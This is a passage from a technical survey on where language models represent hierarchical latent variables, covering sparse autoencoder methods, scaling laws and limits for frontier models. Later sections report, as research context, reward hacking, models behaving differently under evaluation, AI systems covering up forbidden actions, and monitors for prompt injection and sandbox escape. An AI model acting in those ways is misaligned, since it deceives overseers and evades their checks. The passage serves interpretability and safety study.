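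Measures of how much computation a model uses can't show whether abstraction climbs through the layers or peaks in the middle, because they don't identify what the model is computing. Kervadec and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, estimated how much of a model's computation each prediction requires. They found no evidence that models generally use only a small part of the network, and the distribution of this amount across inputs was similar in different models. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) adds that the smallest useful subnetworks draw mainly on early layers, and that rarer words and more uncertain predictions involve more computation. Any network whose later steps build on earlier ones would plausibly rely on early layers, whether or not it builds a tree.

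### Spans and concepts

These studies use "abstract" in two senses. In the RHM, a more abstract variable covers a longer span, as a clause covers more words than a phrase. Dog, mammal and animal form a different kind of hierarchy. In "a dog barked", all three describe the same word, so none covers a longer span than the others. The RHM makes no prediction about such categories. Once a model has read "dog", it doesn't need more tokens to establish that the word refers to an animal, so there is no reason to expect the broader category to appear at a later position or last longer.

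In Llama-3.2-3B, the layer where a concept is most readable seems to depend more on how many words the model has to combine than on how general the concept is. Readability peaked in earlier layers for edibility, a property of thousands of things, than for the quite specific connection between a church and an organ. Similarly, in Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson's percolation networks, broad classes did not become readable later than narrow ones.

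The two hierarchies are easy to confuse because they often coincide in running text. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model lists of 80 words in four blocks of 20, each drawn from a single category such as animals. Words from the category appeared in the lens readout at the start of its block, stayed there throughout, and disappeared within a few words after the next block began. When the words in a list were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any point, and older ones dropped out as the list continued.

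"Animal" is a broader concept than "shark", but in these lists it also describes a 20-word span, and that span determines how long it stays in the readout. Among results from production models, this is the closest match to the persistence prediction. Unlike in the RHM, nothing in the list marks the end of a block in advance, so the category stays in the readout slightly past the end, until the new words show that it no longer applies.

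## Using the predictions to guide and test interpretability methods

Researchers can use the predictions to choose which positions, layers and checkpoints to examine when looking for latent variables in a model trained on real text. This works only if the predictions hold at least roughly for real text. Researchers can also test an interpretability method by running it on a network trained on data from an RHM, whose latent variables are known. This test requires only that the network demonstrably encodes those variables.

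### Where to look in a real model

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model tracks conditions, such as "if the rain stops by noon". The position prediction suggests probing the last token of the clause instead of averaging over all its tokens, because the earlier vectors can contain only a guess about how the clause will end. In real text, the end of a span is often unclear until the next word or punctuation mark, so the researcher should also probe a few tokens after the clause.

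The layer prediction is most useful for comparing variables within one model, because a model's total depth also affects where a variable appears. Within a model, variables with short spans should become readable in earlier layers than variables with long spans. The last few layers are a poor place to look for either, since they mostly encode upcoming tokens.

The order prediction helps when a developer has published checkpoints from training. If the loss on some kind of text drops sharply, the checkpoints just before and after the drop make a good comparison, because the architecture and test text are the same. However, if the model learns everything in a single step, as Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found in some grammars, there would be no separate stages to compare.

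A code for a latent variable should also change slowly along the text and stay the same when synonyms are swapped. Neither property is enough evidence alone, so a convincing feature in the example would stay active until the sentence no longer needs the condition, stay the same when the condition is paraphrased as "provided it is dry by noon", and change when "if" becomes "because".

### Sparse autoencoders that look for slow features

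A standard SAE encodes each token's activation separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that its training objective amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and that the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position. Real activations violate both assumptions. The preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector, and the vectors' intrinsic dimension grows as the text goes on. The RHM also violates the second assumption, since the completed ideal pattern has one variable at position 16 and five at position 31.

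*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level features. An extra training term trains these features to be more similar to those at the previous token than to those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the features could satisfy this term by never changing.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the resulting features predicted the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, better than standard SAE features did. They were about as good at reconstruction, and they predicted parts of speech as well or slightly worse. What the method finds depends on the timescale. When the training term compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy rose by 11 points on which question a token came from and fell by 10 points on parts of speech.

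Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier activations and a sparse part that is new. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the slowly changing component of Gemma 2 2B's activations, compared with 0.35–0.37 for standard SAEs. In 50 generated stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable part was much more similar within an event than across events, as we would expect if the model keeps a variable for the current event.

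Their evidence about grammar is weaker. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, but most readers first take "the old man" as a phrase. Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable codes recover the correct grouping, partly because the codes for "the old" and "man" are about as similar as those for subject and verb in unambiguous sentences. But because of the causal mask, the vector at "man" is the same whether the text continues "the boat" or "walked home", so the similarity between these two codes can't show that the model has resolved the ambiguity.

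Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training choose a timescale for each feature. Feature j has a state h that combines its previous value with the feature's new activation a:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

The SAE reconstructs the model's activation from these states, so training raises λ_j if remembering the feature helps reconstruct activations at later tokens. Most features were fast, and a few were slow. The slowest features predicted the current subject of a text nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. However, the slowest features were harder to describe from the tokens that activated them. In Gemma 2 2B, the slowest 1% had an automated explanation score of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half.

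Slower features were also more likely to activate at punctuation and conjunctions. This fits the advice to probe the ends of spans, although Luo and colleagues did not test whether the activations occurred at the ends of particular phrases.

They also tried the method on prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. Gemma 2 2B acted as an external monitor, reading records of another model's work. Fast features and standard SAEs detected the injection best when it had just appeared, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next few hundred tokens, while slow features retained a clearer signal.

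Some of that memory may come from the SAE rather than from Gemma. At the highest allowed value, λ = 0.999, the SAE's state keeps 70% of its strength after 350 tokens without new input. Adding the slow features' directions to Gemma's activations changed its judgement more than adding directions from standard SAEs. This shows that Gemma responds to those directions, but not that it kept the signal over that many tokens without the SAE.

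We can also use the RHM to identify what these methods could miss. With s = 2, half the hidden symbols below the root are right-hand children, which the ideal pattern drops as soon as their span ends. A search for slow features would miss them unless the network uses the same directions for left-hand children. A fixed decay rate also can't reproduce the abrupt end that the persistence prediction requires, because the feature then fades at the same rate in the middle of a span as at its end.

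### Blocks of words that change together

A different approach finds candidate spans without looking inside a language model. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to restore corrupted data, in this case text with some tokens masked. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, masked a random share of a passage, let the model fill in the gaps, and recorded which tokens had changed. Repeating this many times shows which tokens tend to change together.

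Let σ_i be 1 if token i changed and −1 if it did not. The correlation between changes at positions i and j is

C_ij = ⟨σ_i σ_j⟩ − ⟨σ_i⟩⟨σ_j⟩

where the angle brackets average over repetitions. After averaging C_ij over many passages, the typical size of a block is

χ = Σ_ij C_ij / Σ_i C_ii

If a passage consisted of independent blocks of n tokens, and each block always changed as a whole, χ would equal n.

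In the RHM, blocks should be largest at an intermediate amount of noise. When few tokens are masked, the rest determine most of the hidden symbols, so changes are isolated. When nearly all are masked, almost everything is redrawn, and changes in different tokens are only weakly correlated. In between, a high-level symbol may change, and if it does, much of its span changes with it. For a nine-level grammar with v = 32 and m = 8, blocks were largest when about 30% of the tokens were masked.

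Real text had a similar peak. In 300 WikiText passages of 128 tokens each, changes were correlated over the longest distance, 7–8 tokens, when about 60% of the tokens were masked. In a Gaussian random field, a standard model of smoothly varying data that has long-range correlations but no hidden tree, this distance kept growing until the noise was complete. Correlations in the data are therefore not enough to produce a peak, although one control can't rule out every alternative to a tree.

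The method had already worked on images. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) measured how image features changed across about 100,000 ImageNet samples. Favero's thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, treats the image and text results together as support for compositional structure in natural data.

A correlation distance of 7–8 tokens is an average, so it doesn't identify particular phrases, and Sclocchi and colleagues leave the grammatical interpretation of the blocks to future work. A researcher could still treat each block as a candidate span, probe a left-to-right model at the block's last token, and check whether the activation there changes more when the whole block changes than when a single word does.

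### A worked test for sparse autoencoders

Cagnetta and Acevedo's five-level network would make a good test case for SAEs. The grammar has 63 variables, tokens included, each with 32 possible values. Exactly one value of each variable occurs in a sentence, so knowing whether 31 of them occurred determines whether the last one did. Representing all the variables would therefore take 63 × 31 = 1,953 independent directions. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the values can't all have independent directions at once.

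The codes don't have to overlap, though. In the ideal pattern, no position needs more than five variables, which take up 5 × 31 = 155 dimensions. Variables at the same level could also reuse the same directions at different positions, so 186 directions would be enough for all six levels. A researcher should therefore first use the joint regression to check which variables the network encodes at each position and how much their codes overlap. If an SAE fails where the codes hardly overlap, the failure has a more basic cause than crowding.

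Layer 3 is a reasonable place to start, because many of its vectors contain several variables but are still mostly a sum of separate codes. A dictionary of 4,096 features is large enough to have one feature for each of the 2,016 values, but not for each of the more than 10,000 legal combinations at position 7. Position 2 would be a poor test, since the SAE could use one feature for each of the 256 possible pairs.

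**Recovery.** The first score measures how well the SAE recovers each value that the network encodes. For each value, take the feature whose activity matches it best. Precision is the share of the feature's activations in which the value is correct, recall is the share of the value's occurrences in which the feature is active, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a feature that responds to only one of a parent's eight synonyms has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/8, so its F1 is 0.22. A separate score should compare the feature's direction with the direction of the value's code. The codes need centring first, because adding the same vector to all 32 codes of a variable changes only the activation's mean.

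The second score counts false features, which don't correspond to any single variable. Because parents and children are correlated, a feature for a child can look like a feature for the parent. Redrawing the parent's rule exposes this error.

Features that combine two variables are harder to spot, because they look clean to anyone who doesn't know the grammar. At position 8 in layer 3, the activation mainly contains a level-3 variable and, more weakly, its right-hand child. An SAE could represent them with 64 features, two of which are active at a time. It could also use one feature for each legal combination, which takes at most 256 features, with only one active at a time. The second solution is sparser, so an SAE's sparsity constraint can favour it even though it is wrong.

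A useful control is to train a second network on sentences with the upper levels removed, as Garnier-Brun and colleagues did. Any upper-level variable the SAE seems to find in that network is a false discovery.

**Intervention.** The third score measures whether changing a feature changes the model's predictions in the right way. At position 4 after layer 2, replace the feature for the actual value of q₁, the level-2 variable for the first four tokens, with the feature for another value. Then generate tokens 5–8 from the grammar as if the new value were true, and measure the model's loss on them:

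effect = (loss without the change − loss with it) / (loss without the change − best possible loss)

The effect is 1 if the model behaves exactly as it should for the new value and 0 if the intervention does nothing. Scoring all four tokens matters because q₁ provides only roughly 0.02 nats of information about token 5 but 1.39 nats about the four tokens together.

Later positions can still attend to the original tokens, so even a perfect feature may not score 1. For comparison, the researcher should replace the entire vector at position 4 with one from a sentence that has the new value. If that also fails, the SAE isn't the cause of the failure.

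### Tests with known answers

Menon and colleagues did early work on SAEs and formal grammars. Bhalla and colleagues credit them with using token order as weak supervision to find features with a stronger causal role.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a more recent benchmark, uses no language model. It generates artificial activations by adding up known feature directions, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can be active only when a broader feature is, as "dog" requires "animal". The features are linear by construction, so if an SAE fails, the reason can't be that a network stored them in another format.

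The best type of SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised linear probes averaged 0.974. The two averages may cover different features, because each SAE feature was scored on its closest match and the probes were scored on the 4,096 most common features. Still, the probe results show that linear functions can identify at least the common features almost perfectly.

Matching pursuit SAEs, which select their features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. As the directions became more crowded, their reconstruction improved while their F1 score fell. A researcher who didn't know the true features could have mistaken the better reconstruction for better features.

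The benchmark tests how well an SAE separates a sum of features. A network trained on an RHM also tests how well the SAE handles features that training produced, including variables built from other variables and a residual that no sum of codes can express. The percolation data from Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson could provide a similar test for nested classes.

We can also judge a grammar as a testbed by whether models trained on its text develop the same internal mechanisms as models trained on real text. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical models on two artificial corpora, one generated by a grammar with documents, segments and sentences, and the other by an n-gram process, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. They compared the results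 with checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which was trained on real text.

After about 6,000 training steps, the grammar-trained model developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Function vectors, which carry a task from a few examples to a new prompt, appeared at about the same time. The n-gram model developed neither. A structural probe, which estimates distances in the parse tree from distances between activations, worked best in layers 5–10, where it recovered about 90% of the tree's links.

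Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy explains these mechanisms, but their two corpora also differ in long-range dependence. In an n-gram process, text outside the fixed window never helps predict the next token, so searching there for earlier occurrences would not improve a model's predictions. A corpus with a lasting topic but no tree would separate the effects of hierarchy and long-range dependence. Their theory also assumes a latent variable that governs arbitrarily long stretches of text, which is an assumption about persistence as much as hierarchy.

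The evidence is less clear for a third mechanism, the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. The metric used here is positive when removing a layer lowers the correct token's score at the next layer. A positive value shows that the next layer depends on the removed one, but not that it compensates for the removal.

### Guarantees about fine detail

Average scores can hide rare failures, which matter if people rely on an interpretability tool for safety. Greenspan and colleagues propose a research programme to develop tools with guarantees about which details can safely be ignored. They call it scale-aware interpretability and base it on the physics of renormalisation. Their proposal raises the questions of how to group details, which of them matter at a given scale, and when small differences below that scale can't affect the result.

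Scale matters for SAEs, for example, because a small dictionary might have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a tool's finest level of detail should match the finest structure the network has learned, but they don't yet have a general way to find that level.

In the RHM, the ideal guarantee is known. Once a span is complete, swapping synonyms inside it should not change later predictions. At position 4 there are only 16,384 legal openings, so a researcher could run all of them and find the largest difference in the trained model's predictions between openings with the same q₁. If a tool gives an upper bound on that difference, this would show whether the bound holds in every case. Running every opening soon becomes impractical as openings get longer.

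### Why failure counts for more than success

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. If an SAE can't recover features when its central assumption holds by construction, there is little reason to expect it to recover them in a language model. The same argument applies to the RHM. If a method misses variables that a simple network demonstrably encodes, the claim that it recovers whatever variables a network encodes is false.

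Suppose that 95% of methods that work on real models would pass the grammar test, and that 50% of those that don't work would also pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method works by only 1.9, while a failure divides them by ten. These percentages are illustrative, but a failure will be stronger evidence than a pass whenever the test is much easier than the real task.

A failure counts this heavily only if the test is fair. The network must encode the variable in a format that the method is meant to handle, and the researcher must have chosen suitable settings. The grammar must also have the properties of real text that the method reasonably relies on. For example, a method designed to find topics lasting hundreds of tokens could fail on 32-token sentences and still be useful. Similarly, SAEs are often used to look for rare features, but all values of an RHM variable are about equally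 common.

Success is weaker evidence because the researcher already knows how many variables the grammar has, where their spans end and how large a dictionary to use. Tests on grammars with varying trees, unequal rule probabilities and longer sentences would remove these advantages one at a time. If a method failed after one of these changes, its developers would have a specific problem to fix. A method that passed every test would still need testing on real models.

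## Limits of carrying the results over to frontier models

Frontier models differ in text, size and training from the transformers in these experiments. Safety researchers also often want to find variables that no grammar contains. The theory of how much data a network needs has worked well on real text so far, but the predictions about layers, positions and persistence are harder to carry over to frontier models.

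### Scaling laws from the statistics of real text

The strongest case that the results transfer is a prediction of how fast a language model's loss falls as its training set grows. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives this prediction by comparing signal with sampling noise, as the RHM calculations do, but uses two measured properties of text instead of the grammar.

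One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. Counts of token pairs show that it falls roughly as n^(−β). The sampling noise falls as P^(−1/2), where P is now the number of training tokens. A correlation at distance n therefore stands out once P exceeds about n^(2β), so a model trained on P tokens can use context up to a distance of about

n* = P^(1/(2β))

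The other property is how much a longer context helps. The best possible loss given the last n tokens approaches its limit as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within the distance n*, its excess loss depends only on how far back it can look, which gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

| Corpus | β | γ | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Reduction in excess loss from ten times more text |
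|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

Transformers trained from scratch on each corpus followed the predicted slopes, with no parameters fitted to the learning curves. The loss curves for different context lengths also coincided after rescaling, as the theory predicts. However, the curves for a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories lined up best with a β of 0.6–0.7, below the measured range, even though the model's overall loss still had the predicted slope.

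Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths, because nobody can count every long context. Its value therefore depends on the models as well as the text. The test is still informative, because β comes from counts, the learning curves vary a quantity other than context length, and several architectures gave consistent values of γ.

The general formula also reproduces the RHM result. Going up one level in an RHM multiplies the distance by s, divides the typical correlation by m and multiplies the excess loss by f. So β = log m / log s and γ = −log f / log s, which makes γ/(2β) the exponent derived earlier for transformers.

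However, no realistic RHM has the measured values of β and γ. Since f = m/v^(s−1), β and γ must add up to (s − 1) log v / log s. The measured values add up to about 1.2 for both corpora. With s = 2, that implies a vocabulary of only 2.3 symbols per level, and larger values of s imply even fewer. Unequal rules or varying trees might explain the mismatch. Until someone shows that they do, the result supports the argument about signal and noise more than the RHM's particular tree.

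The formula's success in predicting the loss doesn't establish which layers represent the latent variables, because the formula doesn't account for layers. Parley's 6-layer and 12-layer networks learned at nearly the same rate but made the same variable readable at different layers. The formula's success does support a version of the order prediction, in which models learn to use nearby context before distant context.

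The tests cover usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. With β = 0.94, a hundred times more text should extend the usable context about twelvefold. But the slope of the correlations in WikiText changes beyond about 32 tokens, so this calculation can't simply be extrapolated to frontier scale.

### Unequal rules

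All the rules of an RHM symbol are equally likely, while real words and constructions range from very common to very rare. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the rules at one level of an RHM the probabilities

π_k ∝ k^(−(1+a))

where k ranks a symbol's rules from most to least common, and a larger a makes them more unequal.

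Suppose the unequal rules are the ones that produce tokens. To learn level-h variables from groups produced by the rule with rank k, a transformer that predicts the last token then needs about

P_(h,k) = v m^(2h−1) / ((1 − f) π_k Σ_j π_j²)

sentences. If every probability is 1/m, this is the same as the earlier formula. Each further level still costs m² times as much data, so the scaling exponent should not change. Four-layer transformers confirmed this for several values of a, and even for grammars in which each level-1 symbol had only one rule.

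The discrete steps are less robust. Within a level, learning the rarest rule takes m^(1+a) times as much data as learning the most common one, so each step breaks up into m smaller ones. The network finishes one level before it starts the next if a is less than 1, but the levels overlap if a is greater than 1. The formula gives the following for the example grammar with v = 24, m = 6 and s = 2 at a = 1.

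| Level | Sentences needed, equal rules | Commonest rule | Rarest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,900 | 590 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 249,000 | 21,000 | 760,000 |

The order prediction therefore holds for rules of similar frequency but not necessarily for whole levels. Partway through training, a network may have merged the common synonyms of a symbol while still treating a rare one as unrelated, because common rules provide no information about rare ones. Researchers probing a real model should score common and rare phrasings separately.

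Only one level had unequal rules in these experiments, although Cagnetta and colleagues expect the conclusion about exponents to hold when every level does. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta observed a single drop in loss, which suggests that steps can disappear when a few rules dominate throughout the grammar. But Rohweder and colleagues used a grammar with power-law word frequencies and still saw two sharp drops. The first came as the model learned which tokens could legally come next, and the second as its activations began to reflect the parse tree.

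### Links that no tree contains

A pronoun can refer to someone whose name last appeared three paragraphs earlier. In an RHM, the tokens in a span affect the rest of the text only through the span's hidden symbol. A grammar could pass names up the tree, but each higher symbol would then have to encode every name that later text might depend on. With 10,000 possible names and four people in a chapter, that would take up to 10¹⁶ symbols. A transformer can avoid this by using attention to retrieve the name from its original position.

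Linguistic reference is mainly a problem for the persistence prediction. A person's identity stays useful after the sentence that introduced them ends, and no parent variable replaces it. The theory doesn't determine whether the model carries a code for the person through the text or looks up the name when it reaches a pronoun.

Long-range links also complicate the prediction about learning order. A name that recurs throughout a document creates a strong correlation between distant tokens, which a model might learn before a weaker grammatical relationship between neighbours. In an RHM, typical correlations never rise with distance, but Cagnetta and colleagues found a bump in the correlations at about ten tokens in both of their corpora. They left it out of their fits because they wanted only the broad trend.

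Some of the variables that make up a text's meaning don't correspond to particular phrases. Greenspan and colleagues give setting, speaker identity, topic and emotional tone as examples of context that changes slowly. They also warn that a model may organise its features by a different scale from the one that seems natural in the text. A network may also learn something other than a tree even when a tree fits the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical process could explain the training data equally well, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one.

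Rohweder and colleagues' theory goes beyond closed spans. The far-reaching latent variable it assumes can also reappear in separate places, each of which provides evidence about it. But the theory doesn't predict at which layer or position the variable should be readable.

### Many layers and an unknown number of levels

In the small transformers, the number of levels was known and similar to the number of layers. A tree with two children per symbol over a 100,000-token context would have about 17 levels, while Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers. A level-3 variable might appear at layer 3 if the model starts with one level per layer, at about layer 7 if it spreads the levels over the first half of the network, or at about layer 14 if it spreads them over the whole network.

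The layer prediction therefore gives no useful layer number for a frontier model. Doshi and colleagues and Parley partly addressed this by training deeper networks and showing that computation can spread over extra layers, but their results don't give a way to convert levels to layers when a model's number of levels is unknown.

The prediction that lower levels come first within one model is more likely to carry over, though it too becomes less reliable as models get larger. A wider network has more room to memorise long strings, and some strings are common enough to be worth memorising. For example, a model could recognise "as a matter of fact" in a single step, without first building the smaller phrases inside it.

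### Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

The theory covers models that learn to predict text, but developers then train frontier models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published figures that give an idea of how much this second stage matters. He compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on an index of many capability benchmarks, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report.

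| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores lower than o1. A theory that predicts pretraining loss therefore leaves much of the difference between these models unexplained. The figures don't show whether reinforcement learning creates new latent variables or teaches models to use existing ones better.

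Reinforcement learning could also change the order of learning. A reward for a finished answer is more like the root label in classification than like a next token. With labels, every level needs about the same amount of data, and rule frequencies matter more. When Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart trained networks on labelled sentences with unequal rules, the error eventually fell as P^(−a/(1+a)), with an exponent that depends on the rule frequencies and not on the tree. The analogy is loose, because a model in reinforcement learning generates its own training text.

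Written reasoning could undermine the layer and position predictions more directly. The eight-token opening has level-1 variables p₁ to p₄, level-2 variables q₁ and q₂, and level-3 variable r. A network that works one level at a time without writing anything down needs three nonlinear steps to reach r. A network that can write might output p₁ to p₄ as tokens, read them back, combine them into q₁ and q₂, write those down, and combine them into r. Each step could take place in layer 1, and r would become readable several tokens after its span had ended, so a researcher who probed only layer 3 at the eighth token would miss it.

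Some evidence suggests that language models represent trees in reasoning as well as in grammar. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover a node's depth in a tree and the distance between two nodes. In models that performed artificial tree-traversal tasks, the probes identified low-dimensional subspaces, and ablation experiments showed that good performance depended on them. The probes found similar but weaker structure in mathematical reasoning. These results support the idea that models encode some non-grammatical hierarchies linearly, but they aren't evidence that the levels of a hierarchy correspond to the layers of a model.

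Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A variable that one model writes down may therefore be computed only internally by its successor. As this happens, theories about layers become more relevant, but a variable's location in one model becomes a less reliable guide to its location in the next.

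Researchers can look for such internal steps without knowing the tree. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, an improved version of the Jacobian lens. The original averages over all positions equally, including those with very noisy gradients. The new version sorts activations into clusters, fits each cluster separately and learns to discard most of the clusters that give poor readouts. In preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning. It is still a single linear map at each layer, so a linear method can read at least some of these variables.

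### Variables without a span

A safety researcher may want to know whether a model intends to deceive someone or suspects that it is in a test. Neither variable generates a fixed stretch of text, and no grammar supplies the correct labels. Part of the theory still applies if we define a latent variable Z by its usefulness for prediction. Z is useful if

P(future | past) = P(future | Z, R)

where R stands for the other variables the model keeps, and R alone would give worse predictions.

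Clues to a user's occupation, for example, may be scattered through a conversation, and the occupation can affect what the user writes at any later point. Learning this variable improves text prediction only if the clues are statistically related to other text. The data needed grows as the inverse square of the correlation, so a variable with a tenth of the correlation needs about a hundred times as much data. The prediction about learning order then becomes that models learn strong, common regularities before weak or rare ones.

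No readout can identify the occupation with certainty before the text settles it. Since the clues accumulate gradually, a probe should track a changing probability rather than try to find a single token where the answer appears. The variable should persist for as long as it improves predictions, possibly for the rest of the conversation. But the theory doesn't predict which layer represents the variable unless we know which other variables the model uses to compute it, and a variable's usefulness alone doesn't imply that the model encodes it linearly.

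The results are harder to apply to a model's own intent. Representing an author's intent helps a model predict human text, but the model's own intent played no part in generating that text. The model might represent both in the same way, but researchers would have to test this. A probe trained on fictional liars could fail to detect when the model itself is lying.

A model's awareness that it is being tested may not be a single variable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that engaged in "metagaming", or roughly, adapting to what an evaluator seems to want. These models often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model thinks the test is measuring. A probe that detects only whether the model thinks it is being tested would miss differences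 in what it thinks the test measures.

Researchers have nevertheless found signals of this kind in large models without using a theory of grammar. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't require faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

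Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which an agent earns a reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Labels for reward hacking can come from the agent's behaviour, although a grammar can't provide them. These results make linear probes look promising for variables that don't correspond to a span of text, but they don't test any of the RHM's predictions about where variables are represented.

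### Results from a single run

Some of the findings need to be replicated on the RHM itself before asking whether they transfer to frontier models. The evidence for the order prediction comes from many grammars. In the study of unequal rules, for instance, each transformer learning curve averages over eight grammars and initialisations. But those transformers had no residual connections, normalisation or feed-forward networks. Removing these parts didn't affect performance on RHM data, but it could change where a network stores its latent variables.

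By contrast, the only full map of layers and positions, by Cagnetta and Acevedo, covers a single network. Its clean match at levels 1 and 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, since it repeats across the whole sentence, but the less regular pattern at levels 3 and 4 could be.

The procedure Doshi and colleagues use would suit a replication. They train a separate linear classifier for each layer and latent variable, always at the last token of the variable's span. They also train classifiers on one artificial language and test them on another with the same upper rules. If a classifier works on both, the network must use similar directions for the shared variables, which an ordinary probe can't show. Repeating this with different random seeds, grammars and network depths would distinguish general results from those specific to one run.

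### What laboratories are working on

The largest laboratories have moved away from trying to map everything inside a model. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

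Lindsey's reasons include incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems chosen for their direct importance to safety.

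These priorities reduce the need for a complete list of latent variables and their locations. A monitor can work with one variable that can be read reliably somewhere in the model, and developers with good labels can try every layer. Predictions about location would help more when labels are scarce, or when a probe has failed and researchers need to decide whether the variable is missing or they looked in the wrong place.

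An ordinary RHM network also can't show whether a frontier model would evade monitoring, because the network isn't rewarded in training for hiding a latent variable from a probe. Kaplan argues that monitors can help track specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if developers improve the monitors in proportion to the models. He also wants developers to test directly whether models can evade monitoring.
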